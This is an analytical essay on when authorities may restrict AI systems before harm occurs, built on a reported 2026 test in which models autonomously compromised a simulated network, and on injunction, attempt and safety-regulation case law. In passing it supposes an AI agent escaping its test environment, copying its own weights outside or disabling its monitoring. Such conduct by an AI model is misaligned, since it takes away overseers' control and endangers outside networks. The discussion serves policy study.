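# When regulators may act against AI systems before harm occurs

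## Acting before harm: the stages, the terms and the two ways to err

A public authority acts against an AI system before harm occurs when it restricts, suspends or stops the system's development or use because evidence points to serious harm that has not yet happened. The order may apply to a developer still training a model, a company running one internally, or a product already on sale. In each case the authority must justify the order by showing a danger, since no injury or loss has occurred.

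A test in Britain at the end of 2026 shows what such a decision involves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two models from the American developer OpenAI had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

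Nobody was harmed in this test, and its conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. No human team defended the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's agency for network defence, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, and AISI regards its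 figures as a minimum. OpenAI had put the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale two weeks earlier, with tighter safeguards than the pre-release version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. An official with the power to suspend GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to decide whether to do so on this evidence.

### Warning sign, risk, harm and trigger

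Harm, or completed harm, is injury, death, damage or loss that has already happened. Risk combines the chance of a future harm with its size. A warning sign is an observed fact, such as a dangerous test result, that makes a later harm more likely but is not itself that harm. A trigger is the condition that must hold before an authority may intervene.

The Zero Energy result is a warning sign. Competent people can accept it as a fact and still disagree about the risk, which depends on who gets access to the model, how well the safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. A legislature can tie the trigger for regulatory action to a fact, such as a test score or the amount of computing used in training, or to a judgement, such as an official's finding that serious harm is likely. A factual trigger is easier to apply, but it can catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones when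 the measure is a poor guide to danger. A judgement-based trigger fits individual cases better but gives the developer more to dispute, especially if the law also requires the harm to be "imminent", a word that courts interpret in more than one way.

Even after harm has occurred, a regulator may be unable to trace it to a particular AI system. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, announced disruption to its online services and then confirmed a cyberattack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not named a tool or completed a forensic finding. The attack therefore gave a regulator no ground for an order against any particular model, though it was a warning sign about what attackers now attempt.

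### Where an authority could step in

A general-purpose model takes months to develop. According to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers collect data, train a base model, refine it, build it into a product, deploy it and monitor it. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Seven points matter to an authority deciding when to intervene.

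| Point of intervention | What an outside authority can know | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | The chips, computing power and money involved; nothing measured about the model | Everything, since no model exists |
| Training | Test results on unfinished versions, if the developer shares them | The whole run: the developer can stop it and delete the weights, at the price of money and time |
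| Internal use | What the company chooses or has to disclose | Further use inside the company, though not what the model has already done to outside systems |
| Release | How the model behaves with many users and outside researchers | Access through the company's own servers, but not copies of weights that others have downloaded |
| Warning sign | One specific fact about one system | Whatever the stage at which the sign appears still allows |
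| Near miss | How a harmful chain of events unfolds, and which barrier or piece of luck broke it | The next occurrence |
| Completed harm | The damage and, after an investigation, perhaps its cause | Repetition only |

The first four rows list successive stages in a model's life. A warning sign or a near miss can occur at any of them, so a law that lets an authority act on a warning sign must also specify whether the power covers a model in training, one in internal use, or only one on the market. An example of a near miss is an AI agent that leaves its test environment and reaches a live company network, where a security team cuts it off before it does damage.

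A large training run is hard to hide. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive phase, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But the size of a run only imperfectly predicts what the model will be able to do. Developers now add much of a model's ability after initial training, and still more by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues therefore question how long thresholds based on training compute will work. Tests during and after training give regulators better evidence of a model's abilities, provided that the developer runs them and shares the results.

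Developers already hold back at several of these points. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, and paused some work on it. In September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive left open the possibility of a longer delay, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The companies made these choices themselves, with full access to their own models. An authority would need a legal power to impose the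 same pause on an unwilling developer, and enough evidence to meet the conditions for using that power.

### Rules for everyone and orders against one system

Most debate about preventing AI harm concerns rules that bind all developers in advance. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes licensing, mandatory testing before release and restrictions on capabilities as preventive, and incident reporting and the removal of illegal content as responsive. An order that suspends one model because of a test result has features of both, because it comes before any harm but responds to something that has already happened.

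An authority has to prove different things for a licensing law and a suspension order. A licensing law applies to careful and reckless developers alike, so it needs no finding about any particular company, and the legislature can defend it with many kinds of evidence about the whole class of systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers draw on modelling, simulations, historical comparison and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. A suspension order singles out one party, which will ask why the general evidence applies to its system and why a milder measure would not be enough.

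General rules also produce information that regulators can use for individual orders, because a duty to test produces test results. Where testing is voluntary, those results depend on developers' willingness to test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House settled in August 2026 on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. If a developer stays outside such a scheme, an authority may have no warning sign to act on.

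### False alarm and missed danger

An authority deciding whether to act before harm occurs can err in two ways. It can intervene against a system that would have caused no serious harm (a false alarm), or fail to intervene against one that goes on to cause serious harm (a missed danger).

Test scores show how the choice of trigger affects which models regulators could suspend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside AI evaluator Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. On challenges rated hard, the success rate was 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any at the top level, called elite. A law that allowed suspension once a model solved any hard challenge would cover both models, one that required success on a third of them would cover only Astra, and one that required solving an elite challenge would cover neither.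 The scores don't show which trigger is right, because that depends on what each model would have gone on to do in the world.

Moving the trigger to an earlier stage has the same effect as lowering the score. A power to halt training runs because of their size would stop dangerous models before they existed, but it would also stop many harmless ones. A power that applies only after harm has occurred produces few false alarms but never prevents the first disaster. With the same evidence, an authority can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, though better evidence can reduce both. How early to set the trigger therefore depends partly on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm each kind of error does.

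When an authority misses a danger, people are harmed and an inquiry usually follows, but a company whose harmless system was blocked can seldom prove the mistake, because the system was never used. To outsiders, an unnecessary intervention looks much like one that prevented harm. An authority will therefore find it hard to learn from its own record whether it acts too often.

Prevention and waiting also burden different people. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers pay first for preventive measures and typically pass the cost on to consumers, whereas victims are the first to suffer from waiting and must then seek compensation through slow and uncertain proceedings. They find prevention most valuable where harm is irreversible or, as in an attack on critical infrastructure, arrives too fast for a later remedy. Their main reservation is that prevention requires prediction, and predictions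 about a technology with so many uses tend to produce overbroad rules. An order against one system based on specific evidence is less open to that objection, though a badly drafted order can still stop a great deal of harmless use.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the tension between controlling a technology early and controlling it late. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harmful effects are clear, firms, users and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that are cheap to correct, rather than simply acting early, so that a mistake made in ignorance does little lasting damage.

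Bommasani and colleagues make a related point from the history of the internet, where early design choices shaped the system for decades. The dilemma arises over a shorter period within the life of a single AI model. At the planning stage, an authority could stop the project entirely but knows almost nothing about the model. After release, it can observe a great deal but may be unable to retrieve the model. Testing before release aims to provide knowledge while the model is still easy to control, and how well this works depends on how closely the tests resemble real conditions.

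Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the Collingridge dilemma the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities evolve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or even harmful interventions that may become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Collingridge stressed that technologies become harder to control over time, whereas the evidence dilemma arises because proof is slow. It would remain even if control stayed easy, because developers may replace a generation of models before researchers have established what it does.

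Bengio and colleagues write about public policy as a whole, and their worry about entrenchment applies most to statutes and standing institutions. An order against one model can expire after a few weeks unless the authority renews it on fresh evidence. That makes an early mistake easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted, although the developer cannot recover the weeks it lost to competitors.

### Why AI sharpens the problem

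AI capabilities change within months, but Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation takes years. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over two years, doubling every eight months lengthens the tasks eightfold, and doubling every five months lengthens them almost thirtyfold. The trend may not last that long, but a legislature that writes today's hardest test into a statute should expect the test to go out of date. Evidence goes out of date too. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations that their cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably obsolete.

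A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards overnight. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can then run the model unmonitored, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Testing with safeguards disabled, as the AI Security Institute did, therefore comes close to the ordinary situation of an open-weight model, though it seems artificial for a commercial product. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones in cyber capability by less than the 6 to 10 months measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might not repeat the most recent jumps. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* attributes to the institute a forecast that open-weight models may reach abilities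 comparable to Astra's in 2027. If that is right, suspending one closed model would give defenders time, perhaps a year, but would not remove the danger. An order against an open-weight model has to come before publication to have much effect.

Companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know little about these systems, partly because developers are protecting trade secrets. In August 2026 the public learned that Astra might be dangerous because OpenAI chose to announce it. Internal use can lead to harm, since a model that writes software or runs security tests inside a company may be able to reach other people's networks. A regulator whose power begins at release cannot act during this period, and by the time it can, the developer has already made its plans and found its customers.

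## How courts and criminal law treat harm that is still being prepared

Civil courts can forbid an act that threatens someone's rights, and criminal courts punish attempts and some kinds of preparation. International lawyers have argued since the 1840s about when a state may use force before an attack on it begins. These rules predate AI, but they contain worked-out answers about how likely, how close and how serious a harm must be before someone may act to stop it.

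### Injunctions against feared harm

An injunction is a court order to do something or to refrain from doing it. A claimant normally asks for one after a wrong has begun. A *quia timet* injunction (Latin for "since he fears") forbids a wrong that the claimant only expects. In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), the court called this "protective justice" and said it would act at once on evidence that an injury would otherwise follow, but would not rule on hypothetical facts.

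The classic statement of what a claimant must prove comes from *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885). A paper manufacturer sued neighbours upstream who were heaping up chemical waste, which would in time release a liquid that could ruin the river water he used. Mr Justice Pearson required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage, if it came, would be very substantial. He was inclined to add that the damage must be irreparable, in the sense that the claimant could not protect himself later if the court refused to help him now. The manufacturer lost because the neighbours might, with care, keep the liquid out of the river, and someone might find a way to make it harmless before it began to flow. A developer could similarly answer an early application against an unfinished model by saying that it will fix the safeguards before release.

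Later judges loosened the requirement that harm be imminent. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), a landowner had cut into a slope, which could eventually undermine a neighbour's farmhouse. Lord Justice Russell said that the probability of future injury is "not an absolute standard" and that the court should aim at justice between the parties. He took "imminent" to mean only that a claimant must not come to court too soon. On that approach, a judge may accept a lower probability of harm where the harm would be worse.

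The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Lloyd v Symonds, Anderson and Lucas* (1998), a nuisance case. Lord Justice Chadwick said that the trial judge should have looked for a "strong probability" that the defendants would break the law unless restrained. The judge should also have considered whether the damage would be so grave and irreparable that money could not make up for it, even if a court granted an injunction as soon as the breach occurred. This second question matters a great deal for AI, because an injunction the day after release can still stop a model that runs on the company's own servers but can do almost nothing about published weights.

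*Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown* (2018) is the usual modern restatement. The owner of a former brewery site in Leeds feared that unknown people would occupy it with caravans, dump waste there and hold illegal raves. Mr Justice Marcus Smith applied the two requirements from *Lloyd* and granted a final injunction. Squire Patton Boggs (2018), a law firm, notes that the owner had already taken steps to secure the site, and concludes from the case that an order must be no wider than necessary. The judge also said that a mandatory injunction, which compels the defendant to act, is harder to obtain than a prohibitory one. An order not to publish a model's weights would be prohibitory, while an order to build better safeguards or delete the weights would be mandatory.

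English judges still vary the wording of the test. In a university's case against protesters, which Napthens' *Quia timet injunction persons unknown* summarises, Mr Justice Constable was satisfied by a "strong possibility", or a "sufficiently real and immediate risk", that they would return. That sounds easier to meet than a strong probability. But no one appeared for the protesters to argue for a stricter test, as a large AI company certainly would. *Hooper* and *Vastint* both remain in use. Uniper, an energy company, included them in its *Claimant’s Authorities Bundle for Hearing on 30 July 2025* (2025), the collection of cases it put before the court.

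### The American demand for likely harm

US federal courts require a minimum probability of harm before they grant a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it might injure marine mammals. The lower courts had held that claimants with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) called that standard "too lenient" and required irreparable injury to be likely. The claimant must also be likely to win the case, and must show that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order (Justia, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, 2008). The groups also lost on hardship and public interest, because the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training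 plainly outweighed their interests.

In 2011, after the Supreme Court's decision, the federal appeals court for the western states kept a version of the "sliding scale", under which strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. Claimants whose legal case is uncertain can use it there, but they must show that irreparable harm is likely. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008) therefore goes a little too far in describing the Supreme Court's decision as the end of the scale.

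Suppose an authority could prove a 10% chance that releasing a model would lead to an attack killing 1,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, but a 10% chance is not "likely", so under *Winter* an application for an injunction should fail. An English judge who followed *Hooper* could take the size of the disaster into account, but one who required a strong probability would probably also refuse. The comparison is imperfect because *Winter* concerned an order before trial and *Vastint* a final one. A legislature can still give a regulator a lower threshold, as many safety statutes do.

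### Where a criminal attempt begins

Unlike an injunction, which forbids an act, a conviction for attempt punishes what someone has already done, so criminal courts look for blame as well as danger. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to commit the offence and did an act "more than merely preparatory" to it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases* takes these two elements from a judgment by Lord Bridge in the House of Lords, which upheld a conviction although the defendant could not have committed the full offence. He believed he was handling illegal drugs, but the packages held harmless vegetable matter, so a person can be guilty of an attempt that never endangered anyone.

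No precise formula separates preparation from attempt. A 2009 High Court judgment held by The National Archives discusses a man who climbed onto a greyhound track mid-race because his dog was losing. He hoped the stewards would declare the race void so that he could reclaim his stake. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet gone to the bookmaker to ask for the money. LCCSA's *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010), a case note from a London solicitors' association, reports a more general test, which is whether the conduct is close enough to the final act to count, as a matter of common sense, as part of carrying out the plan.

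*Regina v Campbell (Tony)* (1991) shows how close a person can come to committing a crime before preparation becomes a criminal attempt. Police had seen Campbell lurking near a post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He left, came back with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and was within a yard of the building when they arrested him. He admitted that he had meant to rob it but said he had given up the idea. A jury convicted him of attempted robbery, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Justice Watkins said that several acts remained undone and that Campbell had not even reached a place from which he could carry out the robbery.

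American law often starts earlier. The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for state legislatures, defines an attempt as a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The code lists acts that a judge may not rule legally insufficient if they meet that requirement. They include scouting the planned location of the crime, and having materials for the crime at or near that location with no lawful purpose for them there.

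Campbell's conduct fits both examples. He had looked over the post office and was beside it with the gun and the note, and the note had no innocent use. A jury could have convicted him under the code. His best argument would have been the code's defence of renunciation, which protects someone who abandons a crime completely and voluntarily, but not someone who stops for fear of getting caught. In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a federal appeals court used the substantial-step test to uphold the attempt convictions of men who had gone to a Brooklyn bank with shotguns but never started the robbery.

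The results differ because the English test depends mainly on what the defendant still had to do, while the American code's test depends mainly on what he had already done and how strongly it confirmed his purpose. Under the English test, police who want a conviction for attempted robbery may have to wait until the robber reaches the counter. The difference may be narrowing. Card and Molloy (2018), in *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, think that English courts may follow a New Zealand decision and consider the defendant's intention when they judge whether an act went beyond preparation.

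### Offences that punish preparation

Legislatures have created separate offences to cover much of the conduct that comes before an attempt. In English law, it is an offence to carry an article for use in a theft while away from home, which could have applied to Campbell. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism if the person intends to commit it or help another to do so, with a maximum sentence of life. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which comes closest to AI, makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, whether or not any hacking follows. However, England has no general offence of preparing a crime. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, suggested one in 2007 but dropped the idea in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) after many of those it consulted objected.

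In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examine offences that criminalise preparation for harm. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but question how far it may use punishment to do so. Convicting someone who has only begun to prepare treats them as if they could no longer change their mind. The harm may also depend on what someone else later chooses to do, and Ashworth and Zedner doubt that a person should answer for another's choice without some real involvement in it. They also worry about how broad these offences can be. When the outward act is as ordinary as buying a chemical or downloading a file, guilt depends almost entirely on what police and prosecutors infer about its purpose.

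These objections are strongest against punishment. A temporary order that stops a release does not label anyone a criminal, and a developer that changes its plans can ask for the order to end. But the point about other people's choices also applies to these orders, since much of the harm that authorities fear from AI would come from users.

### Bans on AI tools made for abuse

Britain now has a preparation offence specifically for AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The prosecution need not show that anyone has produced an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals.

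Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law when the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the official text still marked it as not in force on 25 August, the last date for which its status is clear. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some of the Act's provisions began on 29 June. Under section 255, section 72 needs separate commencement regulations from the Secretary of State.

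The government gave its reasons in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet of May. The images were already illegal, but the models that offenders had tuned to produce them were not. One web page linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse, so these tools already contribute to continuing harm to real people. In the factsheet, the government also promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court will apply the wording of the Act rather than this statement of policy, but the wording mostly supports it. A general image model is not "made or adapted" for abuse merely because someone could misuse it.

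The offence avoids several of Ashworth and Zedner's objections because a tool made for this purpose has hardly any innocent use. The accused still bears some burden, since someone who unknowingly possesses or supplies such a tool must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A ban on possession can also obstruct safety testing, so a separate part of the Act lets the Secretary of State authorise organisations to hold these models and study what they can do.

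The European Union chose a wider test. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service and using them. Violators face fines under the Act rather than prison sentences, with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

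According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban applies to a provider if such images are the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. A provider can therefore break the rule without wanting anyone to make such images. The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off output. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release adds that providers may still market systems with adequate technical safeguards against such material. This exception keeps the ban from covering every capable image generator.

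Neither legal model extends easily to hacking or biology. Defenders use the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses in a network, so a test based on the developer's purpose would not cover most general-purpose AI models. A foreseeability test would cover nearly all of the strongest ones, and the dispute would then be about whether their safeguards were adequate.

### Two readings of imminence

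Lawyers usually trace the imminence requirement in self-defence to the burning of the steamboat *Caroline*. On 29 December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the ship, which had been carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. At least one American died. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, he argued, it could do nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the principle in 1842 but maintained that the attack had met it.

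Read literally, Webster's formula requires the attack to be close in time. More recent writers argue that, with modern weapons and secret networks, the moment just before an attack may be too late to stop it. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts preferred a test based on the "last feasible window of opportunity". Under this test, a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the state will lose its chance of an effective defence if it waits, even if the attack is still some way off.

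Reading "imminent" to mean the last chance to prevent harm is risky, because a pessimistic official can see almost any moment as that chance. A US Justice Department paper leaked in 2013 said that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Critics replied that this left the word "imminent" with little meaning.

The two readings often lead to different conclusions when applied to a model about to be released. The table assumes that the authority already has good evidence of grave harm, so only imminence is in dispute.

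| Planned release | Imminence as closeness in time | Imminence as the last chance |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, misuse expected within days | An order is available | An order is available until publication |
| Published weights, misuse expected in a year | No order yet | An order is available until publication |
| Company's own servers, misuse expected within days | An order is available | An order is available only if withdrawal after release would come too late |
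| Company's own servers, misuse expected in a year | No order yet | No order yet, since the company can withdraw the model later |

The last-chance reading is sometimes the narrower of the two. If a company can detect misuse and cut off the users before they do serious damage, release is not the last chance to prevent that damage, even if the misuse starts at once. For published weights, this reading fits the facts better than a count of days, because the developer loses control on the day of publication. It could also allow regulators to act during training or internal use if there were strong evidence that the model might escape or thieves might copy the weights.

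The military version applies only to an attacker who is clearly committed to an attack, a safeguard that AI cases may lack. A developer with a release date has committed to publishing a model, not to causing harm, and the people who would misuse the model may not have thought of doing so yet. An authority that relies on the last chance to act therefore needs other strong evidence of danger. Otherwise it could block any release of weights merely because the release can't be reversed.

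### What carries over to AI

The law of attempt is hard to apply to AI developers because it requires intent. A developer that sells a powerful model usually intends to make money, and being careless about what customers will do with it is not the same as intending to commit their crimes. The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes somewhat further, because a person can be guilty of assisting an offence that nobody goes on to commit. The person must do something capable of helping, and must believe both that the offence will happen and that the act will help. But a general expectation that some of a model's millions of users will misuse it would probably not be enough, and the Act gives a defence to people who acted reasonably.

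The model cannot commit an attempt either, because the 1981 Act applies to persons and software is not legally a person. People disagree about whether a model can have intentions, and an authority should not have to settle that question before it stops a dangerous system.

A legislature could still borrow the American test's focus on outward acts and list acts by a model that allow a regulator to intervene, such as copying its own weights to an outside server. The Model Penal Code's examples work because they confirm a human purpose for which there is usually other evidence, such as Campbell's confession. A model might switch off its monitoring because of a software fault, or because a tester told it to. A listed act would therefore give the regulator a reason to stop the system and investigate, but the regulator would be much less certain what the act meant than it would be with a human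 defendant.

Injunctions suit AI systems better than criminal law does, because a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant wants the harm, only that a wrong is sufficiently probable and that a later remedy would fail. But the harm occurs only if a user obtains the model, gets past its safeguards and finds a vulnerable target. If each step had an even chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight, which is too low for a court to call a strong probability.

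When many people try to misuse an AI model, serious damage to someone can be nearly certain even though each potential victim faces little risk. Suppose that 50,000 people try, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and the average number of successes is five. But if the attempts are spread evenly over 100,000 companies, each company faces a risk of about one in 20,000, so it would lose an application for an injunction. A public authority could rely on the total risk, provided that the law lets it sue or issue an order on behalf of the public.

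It would also need figures that a court would believe, and those in the example are invented. The Zero Energy result does not provide them because the test did not measure how many customers would attempt an attack or how often the commercial safeguards would fail. The developer has much of that information in its usage records and internal tests. An authority that cannot compel the developer to share this information may fail to prove even a danger that the developer considers likely.

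## How safety regulators are allowed to act before an accident

Legislatures often let safety agencies act on weaker evidence than a court would require from an ordinary claimant. The threshold depends on statutory words such as "endanger", "significant" or "unreasonable", and judges decide how much evidence each word requires. The leading cases concern pollution, chemicals, vehicles and aircraft.

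### What "endanger" means

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began processing low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushing the waste into Lake Superior, eventually at about 67,000 tons a day. From 1973, the governments suing the company argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos, which were reaching the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Workers who inhale asbestos have higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking the fibres was dangerous. After a 139-day trial with more than 100 witnesses, a judge ordered the discharges to stop at once, which meant closing the plant.

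The company appealed, and the 8th Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, decided *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 1975. The judges found no proof that the waste had harmed anyone, and they could not say that future harm was more likely than not. Researchers had examined tissue from dead Duluth residents and found virtually no fibres from the plant. But the theory that swallowed fibres cause cancer was medically plausible. Dr Brown, a medical expert at the trial, said that as a scientist he could not draw a conclusion, but as a doctor he wanted the fibres out of the water. The court held that a "reasonable medical concern" was enough under a water pollution law that covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

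The judges overturned the order to close the plant immediately because the health effects were uncertain and shutting a plant with more than 3,000 workers was certain to cause damage. They gave Reserve a reasonable time either to move its waste disposal onto land, which the company expected to cost $243 million, or to close. Reserve had to start reducing its dust emissions immediately because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger. Either side could ask for a different timetable if new research changed the assessment of the health risk. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*, the company began using an inland pond in 1980, about five years after the ruling.

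The 8th Circuit had borrowed part of its reasoning from a dissent in a dispute over leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce lead, using its power to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. That would have been very hard, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and a blood test can't show where the lead came from. In 1974, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit agreed with the manufacturers. The full court reheard the case and sided with the EPA by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright, who had dissented in 1974, wrote the majority opinion.

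Wright reasoned that people are endangered when harm threatens them, and that "no actual injury need ever occur". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Ethyl, a manufacturer of lead additives, argued that harm must at least be probable, but Wright refused to set a fixed probability. In his view, danger depends on both likelihood and severity, so a small chance of very serious harm can justify regulation. A 10% chance of a deadly attack, too low for an injunction under *Winter*, could justify regulation under *Ethyl*.

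The D.C. Circuit also compared the fuel provision with another section of the Clean Air Act. That section applied to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the court read as requiring actual harm. An early version of the fuel provision would have required the agency to make "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress removed that requirement. The court concluded that the agency had to give adequate reasons for a judgement about risk, but did not have to prove it as a fact. A bill that requires an AI regulator to "find" that a model is dangerous would therefore probably give the developer more to challenge than one that requires the regulator to consider the evidence and explain its decision.

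### "May present an imminent and substantial endangerment"

Under the US waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the EPA can sue or issue an order when it receives evidence that waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Congress changed "is presenting" to "may present" in 1980. The 8th Circuit had noted in *Reserve Mining* that "imminent and substantial endangerment" implies a greater risk than "endangering" alone. But the word "may" means the agency only has to show that such a danger might exist.

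In this law, "imminent" means that the threat must exist now, though the injury can come much later. The Supreme Court explained this in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), which concerned the same words in a provision for private lawsuits. A company had cleaned up contaminated soil on its land and later tried to recover the cost from the previous owners. It lost because the waste no longer posed a danger. By contrast, chemicals leaking towards a well could qualify even though any illness might be twenty years away.

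This reading is close to the last-chance view of imminence. An AI law with the same wording could cover a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before anyone had misused it. The authority would still need evidence about that particular model and have to show that the possible harm was substantial.

### The Benzene case and significant risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit.

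Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices on this point, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before setting a permanent standard, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

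Stevens also said, with the support of only two other justices, that OSHA must show it is more likely than not that a significant risk exists. OSHA can do this without showing that any given worker will probably die. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death can be significant, and OSHA would have to show only that the risk is probably about that large. Stevens added that OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists, and could use medical monitoring to check later whether it had set the right limit.

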